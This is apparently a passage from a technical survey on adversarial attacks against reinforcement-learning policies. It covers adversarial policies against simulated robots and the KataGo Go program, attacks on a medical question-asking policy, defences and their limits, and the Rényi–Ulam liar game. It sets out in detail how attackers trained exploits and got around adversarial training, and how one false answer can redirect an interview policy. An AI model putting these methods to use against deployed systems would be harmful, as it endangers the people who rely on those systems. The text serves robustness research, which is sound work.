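Purification works best on perturbations that look like noise, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that such defences stop some earlier attacks. But a purifier moves unlikely frames towards likely ones, so it probably does little to the false frames generated by that paper's own attack, which already look realistic and fit the agent's history.

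## Opponents limited to legal moves

Validators and detectors look for false information in the input. When an opponent can only make legal moves, they have nothing false to find, because the policy sees the real position that results. An adversarial policy is trained to make such moves against a particular victim policy.

Limiting opponents to legal moves is a strict test of robustness to feasible inputs, because every position is legal and every observation is true. An SA-MDP adversary can make two states look the same, which may leave even the best policy without a good action. In Go, both players see the whole board, so a loss to a weak opponent is due to the policy's own errors. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary strength and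 robustness.

Some attacks on Go programs use positions that an opponent could not force through its own legal moves. One group made KataGo, a leading open-source program, play badly by adding two moves to a position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, call this input unrealistic because the move history implies that KataGo chose a poor move on the previous turn. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would not need the added moves, because it could make KataGo resign.

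Legal moves can still be implausible. In cooperative games, an attacker can ruin the shared result by doing nothing. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), the adversary held every victim to a reward of zero by collecting no coins. The paper's method limits the attacker to rational play, but it still found a partner with which one policy earned 4.6, compared with 240 with a copy of itself. That policy had learned to assume that the two players would move around each other clockwise.

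### Robots that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play against old versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The other games are a football penalty and sumo wrestling. Each robot observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints.

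As in an observation attack on a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the victim's frozen policy π_v built into it. If a is the attacker's action and b the victim's, the transition probabilities are

$$p_\alpha(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_v(b\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

The attacker needs to see the victim's actions but not its parameters. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

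The adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, while a normal blocker won 47% against the same runner. It never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. In sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did.

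To check whether the victims fail against any unfamiliar opponent, the researchers also tested opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of the running and sumo games but 30% to 50% of the penalties, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the adversary's success in the penalties.

A further control hid the opponent from the runner by replacing its position in the input with a fixed, typical starting position.

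| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, not by obstructing it. Hiding the opponent from the runner is a poor defence by itself, because the runner needs to see a normal blocker to get past it. A runner that ignored its opponent in a random third of games would win about 42% of games against either blocker, while the normal runner wins 53% against the normal blocker and 14% against the adversary. But an attacker who knew about this defence could train against it.

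The attack was much less effective in sumo between four-legged robots than between humanoids. The adversary's joints supplied 15 of the victim's input numbers in the four-legged matches and 24 in the humanoid ones. This fits the idea that higher-dimensional inputs are easier to attack, although a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate fell from almost 90% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. One that trained against both did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

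New adversaries trained against these two runners won at least as often as the first one had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging, because the attacker now had to interfere physically instead of only confusing the runner. The victims were weak players by human standards, though, so their vulnerability could have come from a lack of skill.

### The attacks on KataGo

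Lack of skill can't explain KataGo's losses. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 played at the level of a top-100 European player without search and was much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits per move.

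The adversary trained from random initial weights in games against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it queried KataGo's network for the reply. This is a grey-box attack, since the attacker can query the network but can't see its parameters. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones that searched more.

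The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo. When KataGo used a hand-written rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

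Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found the cyclic attack. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Using 600 visits per move, the adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It also won 36 of 50 games when the unpatched program used 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

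KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. Search relies on such estimates, so it helps only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. The attacker can delay the capture for many moves after KataGo's decisive mistake.

The adversary beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals, but loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

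### Three defences for Go

KataGo's developer began adversarial training in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-built positions with a cyclic attack under way. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. After the adversary had trained for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

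Tseng and colleagues retrained the cyclic adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network and reached a 65% win rate at 4,096 visits. They also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. This produced a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from recapturing, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives.

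KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained another adversary for 293 GPU-days, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits by building larger, oblong rings, which the defence had not taught KataGo to handle.

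The second defence, iterated adversarial training, alternated between training the victim and training an adversary in Go, a method also used against observation attacks. In each of nine rounds, the victim trained on 82% self-play and 18% games against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. Each victim learned to beat its adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits and kept its defences against earlier ones. But the final victim lost 59% of games at 4,096 visits to the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against. It also lost to two adversaries trained separately to attack it, although only at low search. Each adversary had started from the previous one, so the victim had trained only against closely related versions of the ring attack.

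The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The transformer played at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits, but a retrained cyclic adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The same adversary also beat a convolutional network trained in the same way, so the weakness was not specific to transformers. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that share its blind spots.

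*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a better result for a network that mixes the two designs, with the cyclic adversary's average success rate falling from 70.44% to 23.91%. This was an existing adversary, so the result doesn't show how the network would do against one trained to beat it.

The table lists the win rates of the newly trained adversaries, which all used 600 visits per move. The last column gives each adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the victim's.

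| Victim | Adversary | Win rate (victim's visits) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, Dec 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, Dec 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
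| Nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New, from early checkpoint | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Nine rounds | New, from original cyclic | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because its own training took only 563 GPU-days. Retraining the adversary against it took 409.

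### Wider coverage or an unrepaired weakness

These results may mean that adversarial training works but has covered too few attacks. The victims quickly learned to beat every fixed adversary, and the nine rounds of defence took only 282 GPU-days. The nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much, so the number of attacks limited the training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against enough attacks might fully protect a Go program, if finding them took less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) takes a step in this direction with MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a policy fails, without training an adversary.

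The other reading is that adversarial training defends against the known attacks but leaves the weakness in place. Nearly all the successful adversaries used some form of the cyclic attack, and these forms look much the same to a person. An amateur who knows the trick can defend against all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. The networks had many examples of such rings but did not learn this general rule. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, yet the new adversary trained against it won more often and needed about a quarter as much additional training.

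Evidence from other multi-agent systems supports the same conclusion. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks by agents that are not the victim's direct opponents. Retraining the victims against three attackers made them more robust, but this assumed that the defender foresaw the attack and knew how many attackers to expect. The robustness collapsed when the number of attackers changed and the attackers were retrained.

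The second reading fits the Go results better. Wider coverage may still work, but if the training data must include each new shape of ring, the defender needs a very large collection to cover a single idea. The researchers did not test KataGo's larger networks, which began to appear in May 2024, or training methods that maintain a varied population of opponents, and either could change this conclusion.

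### What the extra cost buys

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. An outside attacker would not have the defender's eight earlier adversaries, so the two separately trained adversaries are the fairer test. They won at most 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Increasing the search from 512 to 4,096 visits takes about eight times as much computation per move, which a defender may accept. The defended network also lost about 107 Elo points of ordinary strength, and the undefended network won 66% of their games.

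This protection may not last. The ninth adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that the defended network can be attacked even at high search. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little headway for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against strong search. Stopping an attack after 1,401 GPU-days, as the team did with one of its adversaries, therefore doesn't show how close it was to succeeding.

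At low search, the defense added hardly any compute to the attack. The new adversary won over 60% of games against the defended network at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network.

Attackers can also copy an attack without paying to discover it. The team's Go expert beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt at copying the larger cyclic attack by hand, though a narrower cyclic attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. Suppose an attack costs $30,000 to discover and earns $100 per use (invented figures). It would break even after 300 uses, and anyone who copied it would pay almost nothing.

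Keeping the network private would make attacks harder to find, because all of these adversaries trained by querying their victims. But an attacker can train against an open program and use the resulting attack on another. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against, and people have used the cyclic attack to beat FineArt, a closed-source program.

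## Attacks on policies that choose medical questions

A policy that interviews patients receives only what they report, whereas a Go program always has the true position, however misleading its opponent's moves are. Each answer also helps determine which question the policy asks next. Researchers call this kind of task active feature acquisition, which means choosing, for each case, what information to obtain next before making a prediction.

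### A model without false answers

*A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) models the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. Let x be a patient's answers to all d possible questions, y the correct label, S the set of questions asked so far and x_S the answers to them.

- The state consists of S, x and y, but the policy sees only S and x_S.
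- Asking a new question a reveals the answer x_a and earns −αc_a, where c_a is the cost of the question and α sets how much costs matter.
- Stopping earns the negative of the loss ℓ on the prediction f(x_S).

Some versions also fix a hard budget for the total cost. A neural network needs an input of fixed length, so developers fill the unanswered entries with a placeholder such as 0, which the mask of asked questions distinguishes from real answers. The value of a partly completed form is then

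$$V(S,x_S)=\max\Big\{E\big[-\ell(f(x_S),y)\big],\ \max_{a\notin S}\big(-\alpha c_a+E[V(S\cup\{a\},x_{S\cup\{a\}})]\big)\Big\}$$

where both expectations are over what the policy doesn't yet know, given x_S. The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of the best next question.

Suppose the rewards are the same as before, 1 for a correct prediction and −0.02 for each question, and the model's probability of high risk is 0.70. Stopping has an expected reward of 0.70. If one more question is equally likely to move the probability to 0.95 or 0.45, the more likely prediction would then be right 95% or 55% of the time. Asking has an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73, so the policy asks. At a probability of 0.99, another question could add at most 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 penalty, so the policy stops. A false answer that makes the model very confident can therefore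 end the interview before the policy asks a question whose answer would contradict it.

Questions don't change the patient's condition, so a policy that has wasted one can still ask the right one later, whereas the robot that fell down the stairs could never return to its bench. The damage becomes permanent only when the policy stops asking or runs out of questions.

The model also assumes that asking about a feature always reveals its true value. It does not account for patients who lie, misremember or misread the question, so a policy trained on it learns to treat every answer as certain.

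### How AdaptiveFS chooses its questions

*Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning* describes AdaptiveFS, the system that chose the health questions in the opening example. Its two neural networks both receive the answers so far and the mask. The question network is a deep Q-network with one output for each question and one for stopping. The prediction network, or guesser, estimates the probability that the patient will die within four years. Each episode starts with only the patient's age, sex and race filled in.

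Training uses surveys with all the answers already recorded:

1. Draw a patient, with equal chances of picking someone who died and someone who survived.
2. Let the question network pick questions, and reveal the recorded answers one at a time.
3. When it stops, reward it with the probability that the guesser gives to the true label.
4. Switch between training the question network and training the guesser every 1,000 episodes.

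Alternating between the two networks during training keeps each network's target fixed while the other learns. Without this alternation, the AUC with ten features fell from 0.865 to 0.834. Training AdaptiveFS against a learned adversary would add a third network to the cycle.

The printed reward doesn't match the cost-based model, because each question earns a random reward between 0 and 0.1 and only the discount of 0.95 penalizes delay. If stopping now is worth 0.80, asking a useless question first is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81 on average. By this formula, the policy should keep asking until it reaches its limit. Yet in one transcript it asks an 85-year-old a single question, about limitations, and stops with the probability of death at 0.874. The formula therefore doesn't reliably predict when the trained policy stops, and finding out how a false answer affects the length of the interview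 would require running the policy.

The balanced training also changes what the guesser's probabilities mean, because half of the patients in training died, but fewer than 5% of the people in the survey did. If the probabilities are accurate on the balanced mixture and the real death rate is 4.5%, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real risk of 4.5%, and an output of 0.758 to about 13%.

### Six attacks and seven budgets

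In a preprint, Liu retrained AdaptiveFS on 122,019 people interviewed between 2005 and 2009 and tested it on 60,611 people interviewed in 2010 and 2011. On unaltered answers, the policy asked an average of 4.2 of its eight permitted questions.

For each combination of attack and budget, Liu altered the features of 1,000 test patients the model had classified correctly, aiming to change the prediction. A solver then adjusted the altered records to satisfy 247 clinical rules. All the attacks were white-box. They included FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. They also included DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary; the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a change that is both small and effective; and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

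Liu scaled every feature to run from −1 to 1 and used budgets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The table gives attack success rates, which rose with the budget, so the lowest rate is for a budget of 0.1 and the highest is for 2.0.

| Attack | Lowest | Average over budgets | Highest | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.36% | 33.06% | 57.35% | 0.06 |
| BIM | 21.84% | 40.16% | 66.64% | 0.33 |
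| PGD | 23.20% | 44.63% | 71.76% | 0.88 |
| DeepFool | 27.90% | 48.80% | 79.10% | 2.78 |
| C&W | 27.76% | 53.89% | 85.16% | 18.2 |
| AutoAttack | 36.52% | 64.70% | 91.09% | 47.1 |

The main result is that the averages range from 33.06% to 64.70%. They depend on the budgets Liu chose, and including more large budgets would have raised them.

The same budget also allows different amounts of change under different attacks. FGSM and BIM had L-infinity budgets, DeepFool and C&W had L2 budgets, PGD had both, and AutoAttack had a mixture. On this scale, an attacker can reverse one yes/no answer with an L2 budget of 2.0 and all of them with an L-infinity budget of 2.0. The ranking of the attacks is therefore unreliable.

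A success rate of 91.09% can't come from a single run on 1,000 patients, because that would be 910.9 patients. Each rate must be an average over several runs or come from a different number of patients, and Liu doesn't explain which.

### Budgets too large and too small

An L-infinity budget of 2.0 spans the whole scale from −1 to 1, so it allows any change. An 18-year-old can become 85, and a body mass index of 15 can become 45. The attack can turn any patient's record into any other's, including one that the model gives the opposite label. Every patient therefore has a feasible alteration that succeeds, and an ideal attack would succeed 100% of the time. PGD reached at most 71.76% because its search or the later repairs missed the rest.

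Liu acknowledges that clinicians would probably notice such large changes and includes them as a worst case. But in an appendix, Liu defends a budget of 2.0 as plausible with examples only of changes between 0.3 and 0.5. One example raises a patient's age from 45 to 55, which Liu attributes to ageing or measurement uncertainty. A clinic normally knows its patients' ages, and AdaptiveFS has the age before it asks any questions.

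Smaller budgets have the opposite problem. If yes/no answers are coded as −1 or 1, reversing one is a change of 2.0, which no L-infinity or L2 budget below 2.0 permits. Nearly all the features on Liu's list are coded this way, with the clear exceptions of age, body mass index, days spent in bed and how often the patient exercises vigorously. At six of the seven budgets, a patient could therefore change only these numerical answers, and age is hard to lie about. An attack that moves the code for diabetes from −1 to −0.9 gives the network a value that no patient could produce.

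None of Liu's five categories of rules explicitly requires codes to keep their allowed values, and the reported sizes of the changes suggest that many didn't. Each attack changed records by an average L2 distance of about 0.9, less than half the distance needed to reverse a single yes/no answer. That distance is also hard to reconcile with the average budget of 0.89, because an FGSM step of that size on just four features has an L2 length of about 1.8. Clipping and repair could have undone much of each step, but then the paper would need to report separately how many repaired records still fooled the model.

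### Rules for fields that the form lacks

The abstract reports a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible examples, which means that 41 of the 42 combinations of six attacks and seven budgets passed a first check of value ranges. Of the 42, 35 preserved the expected correlations and 40 satisfied all the rules after repair. These figures count combinations, not altered patient records, so a combination could pass while many of its records failed, depending on how the check treated individual patients.

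Several of the published rules can't reject any altered questionnaire because they constrain measurements that aren't among its listed features. One sets an upper limit on blood pressure by age, and another requires high glucose in diabetics.

The pregnancy rule, which allows only women aged 15 to 50 to be pregnant, may even reject unaltered records. The nearest feature on the list is "pregnow999", which Liu describes as "currently pregnant". In the original AdaptiveFS data, 999 was the code for a missing answer. If the feature kept that meaning, it marks people with no recorded answer about pregnancy, who probably include most men, and the rule would flag those men as pregnant.

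Liu also requires the correlation between certain pairs of features to stay near its normal value. Correlation is a property of a group of patients, so this rule can't show whether any one patient's answers are plausible. In another example, a fall in body mass index from 35 to 18 is considered implausible for a 25-year-old because the change is so large, but a clinic that receives only the false record would not know that the value had changed.

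A questionnaire mainly needs simpler rules that keep the codes for each answer consistent. The feature list has separate codes for having and not having been told about a liver condition, and several codes for general health. A patient answers one question about each, so a false answer must change all the codes for that question together. As with the loan data, an evaluation should count an attack as successful only if the record satisfies these rules and causes the model to make an error.

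### Whose predictions changed

AdaptiveFS was 89% accurate before the attacks. Predicting low risk for everyone would be 95.5% accurate, because 4.5% of the people in the data died. AdaptiveFS still ranks patients by risk much better than chance, with an AUC of 0.86. Balanced training makes it catch more deaths but also raise many false alarms.

The accuracy limits what a high-risk label can mean. The model was wrong about 11% of patients. If the test group had the same death rate, missed deaths could account for at most 4.5% of patients, so survivors wrongly labelled high-risk made up at least 6.5%. For the same total error, catching more deaths means raising more false alarms, so even if the model caught every death, only 29% of the patients labelled high-risk would have died.

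The same arithmetic limits what the attack results show. Patients who died made up at most 4.5 of every 89 correct predictions, or about 51 of every 1,000 patients attacked. The rest were survivors correctly labelled low-risk, so the success rates mostly measure how often an attack made the model label a survivor high-risk. Insurance applicants and patients hiding an illness would want the opposite change, from high-risk to low-risk, but Liu gives no separate rate for it. Testing the attacks on 1,000 patients who died and 1,000 who survived would measure both kinds of error.

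Liu's attacks also target only the final prediction. The published algorithm takes the mask of asked questions as given and computes the gradient of the guesser's loss, so the search doesn't use the question network. Liu reports how many questions the policy asked honest patients, but not how many it asked under attack or whether it asked different ones. The paper recommends robustness testing, monitoring and input validation but doesn't test any defence.

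### How one false answer redirects the interview

A false answer affects the guesser's input, the choice of every later question, and the decision to stop. Two patients in the AdaptiveFS transcripts illustrate how an answer changes the later questions. They were 21 and 26 years old, of the same sex and race, and gave the same answer to the first question, about home care. Only the younger one then reported being limited in some way.

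The policy later asked both patients about liver trouble, walking and visits to an emergency department. It asked only the younger patient about going out to events and days spent in bed, and only the older one about diabetes and poor general health. The final probabilities were 0.339 and 0.169. If the younger patient had denied being limited, the policy might well have taken the other route and never asked about days in bed. The five-year age difference may also have influenced the choice. The lie would not have changed the label, because the policy already predicted low risk for this patient, who died within four years.

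A policy trained to avoid redundant questions is especially exposed to such lies, because it loses many chances to notice a contradiction. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (Li and Oliva, 2024) explains that acquiring a feature is wasteful if the answers so far already make its value certain. Among honest patients, someone with no limitations will almost never have spent weeks in bed, so a policy learns not to ask about bed rest after a patient denies having limitations. But that question could expose a false denial.

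The invented example below separates the effect of a false answer from the effect of the questions it leads to. A patient is limited by illness, has spent weeks in bed and doesn't have diabetes. The policy asks about limitations first, then about days in bed if the answer is "yes" or about diabetes if it is "no". The table gives the guesser's predicted probability of high risk in each case.

| Answer about limitations given to the guesser | Second question: days in bed | Second question: diabetes |
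|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (true) | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "No" (false) | 0.60 | 0.15 |

If the patient answers honestly, the predicted probability of high risk is 0.90. If the patient lies but the policy still asks about days in bed, the probability falls to 0.60. If the answer stays true but the policy asks about diabetes instead, it falls to 0.55. The label stays high-risk in both cases, so the lie succeeds only because it changes both the guesser's input and the next question. An attack that kept the original questions, as Liu's published algorithm appears to do, would count this patient as safe.

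A routing question can be dangerous even if its answer alone gives no information about the outcome. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task with d yes/no features and an indicator of which feature determines the label. The indicator alone is independent of the label, but the best policy asks for it first, then for the feature it identifies, and is always right after two questions. A policy that always picks the question with the most immediate information about the label starts with one of the ordinary features and needs 3 − 1/d questions on average, or 2.9 for ten features.

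Now suppose someone who knows all ten feature values lies about the indicator. They can name any feature whose value is the opposite of the true label, then answer the second question honestly. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, such a feature exists unless the other nine all match the correct one, which happens once in 512 cases. One lie can therefore make the best policy predict the wrong label 99.8% of the time. Protecting only the questions that correlate with the outcome would leave the indicator unprotected.

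A classifier with the complete form would also fail on this task, because it would read the wrong feature too. A test of redirected questions therefore needs to compare the policy with a classifier that receives every answer, including the false one.

### An experiment that would measure it

The AdaptiveFS setup is small enough to test nearly every possible lie. The attacker can be a patient who gives at most one false answer in a first test and at most two in a second, always choosing from the answers on the form. Age, sex and race stay fixed, and codes that belong to the same question change together.

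There are nine ways to answer eight yes/no questions with at most one false answer, including answering them all truthfully, and 37 ways with at most two. Allowing any number of false answers gives only 256 possible runs per patient, so testing 2,000 patients would take at most 512,000 interviews. The policy is deterministic after training, so a computer can follow every run without using gradients. For numerical answers, such as days in bed, the tester can try a fixed set of values like 0, 7, 30 and 180.

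For each patient and each false answer, the experiment would compute five predictions:

1. The policy interviews the patient with every answer true.
2. The policy asks the same questions as in the honest interview, but the guesser receives the false answer.
3. The policy chooses its later questions after hearing the false answer, but the guesser receives the true one.
4. The policy chooses its later questions after hearing the false answer, and the guesser receives the false answer too.
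5. A classifier receives all 50 features, with the same answer falsified.

The first four correspond to the cells of the invented table. The difference between the second and fourth measures how much the change of questions adds to the effect of the lie itself, and the fifth shows how much a complete form would protect against it. The tester should report missed deaths and false alarms separately, along with the position of the false answer, the number of later questions that changed and the length of the interview.

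If the second and fourth predictions have similar error rates, a defence designed for an ordinary classifier could address most of the problem. If the fourth is much worse, retraining only the guesser would leave much of the weakness. It would also be useful to vary the limit on the number of questions. The extra damage from redirection should shrink as the limit rises from 8 towards 50, because the order of the questions no longer matters once the policy can ask every question.

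The test tries every pattern of false yes/no answers, so it finds the exact worst case for a given number of them. The loan and Go results, by contrast, depended on the quality of the search.

Testing a policy against honest mistakes requires a separate run in which each answer is wrong with a fixed probability, such as 5%, because a policy could perform well under random errors and still fail against a patient who knows which answer to falsify.

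### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

A policy can also fail because a patient differs from everyone in its training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Active Feature Acquisition*, give the example of a patient with an unknown disease, for whom a policy may request arbitrary features and then predict one of the diseases it knows. They add a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that are unlike the training data. Such detectors usually need the complete input, but theirs works on whatever features the policy has acquired so far:

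1. Train a network to estimate, for any subset of features, the direction in which a slightly noisy input would have to move to become more typical. Do this at several noise levels.
2. For a new case, record the length of that direction at each noise level, using only the acquired features.
3. Compare these lengths with their usual distribution for the same mask.
4. Flag the case if the lengths are too unlikely.

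The detector also affects which features the policy acquires. At the end of an episode, the policy earns an extra reward for having chosen features on which the case looks typical, which reduces false alarms. Li and colleagues note that reversing the reward's sign would reduce missed detections. The reversed version makes more sense for a questionnaire where lies are expected, since the original encourages the policy to avoid questions whose answers look suspicious.

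They tested the method on images, with pixels as the features. Their policy classified images about as accurately as an earlier policy and was much better at detecting unfamiliar ones from the pixels it had acquired. When the earlier policy was trained on photographs of house numbers, the pixels it chose were worse than randomly chosen ones for detecting other kinds of photograph. The pixels that best distinguish one digit from another aren't necessarily the ones that show that a picture contains no digit.

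With every pixel available, the detector separated clothing images from handwritten digits with an AUC of 96.62%, compared with 82.56% for a standard detector designed for complete inputs. When trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on house numbers, however, it reached an AUC of only 74.74%, compared with 95.50% for the standard detector, so the ability to handle any subset of features can greatly reduce detection performance.

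Li and colleagues say that their method isn't guaranteed to withstand an adversary, and that whether an adversarially robust acquisition model exists is an open question. Short questionnaires make attacks harder to detect. With at most 256 possible sequences of yes/no answers, Liu's 122,019 training patients would average about 477 per sequence, so honest people have probably given most of the possible sequences. A detector can flag the rare ones, but a dishonest patient who chooses a common sequence looks normal.

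AdaptiveFS performed almost as well when each interview began with one randomly chosen answer that the policy had not asked for. With ten features, its AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.862. The revealed answer was always true, so this mild test put the policy in unfamiliar states without giving it false information.

Li and Oliva later included the detection of unfamiliar cases in a larger acquisition framework. Aronsson and colleagues mention such detection among several specialised variants of the task, but they don't include false answers in the research directions they discuss. Those directions include better stopping rules, performance guarantees and more realistic evaluation, all of which would have to change if patients could lie. For example, if a stopping rule is based on the model's confidence, one persuasive lie can end the interview.

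The simplest defence to try is to falsify some answers during training. Adversarial training of game players and simulated robots often failed because false observations had no reliable labels and the agents stopped reaching informative states. Neither problem arises here, because the survey records whether each patient died regardless of what the policy believed, and the policy can still ask another question after a false answer. Running the exhaustive test on AdaptiveFS before and after this training would show whether the policy had learned to cross-check answers or only to give each one less weight.

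## Asking questions when some answers may be false

For one idealised case, mathematicians have an exact theory of how many extra questions a policy needs when it has to cross-check the answers it receives. The case is a guessing game that Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam devised independently. A responder thinks of a whole number from 1 to n, and a questioner has to find it with yes/no questions. The responder may lie up to k times. The questioner's strategy is the policy, and k is the perturbation budget.

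Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find one number in a million if the responder may lie once.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose the questioner has a strategy that always finds the number in q questions. The number and the choice of which answers are lies determine the sequence of answers. There are C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k) ways to place at most k lies among q answers, where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of q.

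Two different placements of lies for the same number always give different sequences, because at the first question where they differ, one answer is true and the other false. Sequences for two different numbers must differ as well, or the questioner could not tell the numbers apart. The strategy therefore uses up one distinct sequence for every combination of a number and a placement of lies, and only 2^q sequences exist:

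$$n\left[\binom{q}{0}+\binom{q}{1}+\dots+\binom{q}{k}\right]\le 2^q$$

Finding one number among a million takes 20 yes-or-no questions if every answer is true, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If one answer may be false, each number accounts for q + 1 possible sequences of answers to q questions, because the lie can fall on any of the q questions or not occur at all. With 24 questions, we can distinguish at most 16,777,216 / 25, or 671,088 numbers, which is too few. With 25 questions, the limit is 1,290,555. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie*, credit Berlekamp with this lower bound and Pelc with the proof that 25 questions are enough.

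The table applies the same bound to eight questions, the limit in the AdaptiveFS health questionnaire, and to a million numbers. The last column shows how many questions a simpler method needs if it repeats each of the 20 ordinary questions until one answer has come up k + 1 times.

| Lies allowed | Most cases that 8 questions can separate | Fewest questions for one in a million | Repeating each question |
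|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 28 | 25 | 41 |
| 2 | 6 | 29 | 62 |
| 3 | 2 | 33 | 83 |

If one of eight answers may be false, the questioner can distinguish almost nine-tenths fewer cases than if all were true. In the longer search, allowing for one lie takes only five extra questions. Fraknói, Márton and colleagues (2021), in *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries*, show that each further lie adds roughly log₂ log₂ n questions for n cases, or about 4.3 for a million.

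These figures are limits, and a strategy that reaches them may not exist. Pelc's theorem guarantees one for 28 cases and one lie. For two lies, the best strategy needs at most two questions more than the bound, but even one or two extra questions matter in a short interview. Eight questions can separate four cases, even with two lies, if the true answers follow the patterns 00000000, 11111000, 00011111 and 11100111, because any two of these differ in at least five places. Checking every possible line of play shows that five cases need a ninth question, although the bound allows six cases with eight.

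### A strategy that counts contradictions

To find the number, the questioner has to keep candidates that some answer has contradicted. With one lie allowed, a candidate drops out only when two answers contradict it. Osthus and Watkinson track two numbers: a, the candidates that fit every answer so far, and b, the candidates that contradict exactly one. With j questions left, they give this state the weight

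$$w_j(a,b) = a(j+1)+b$$

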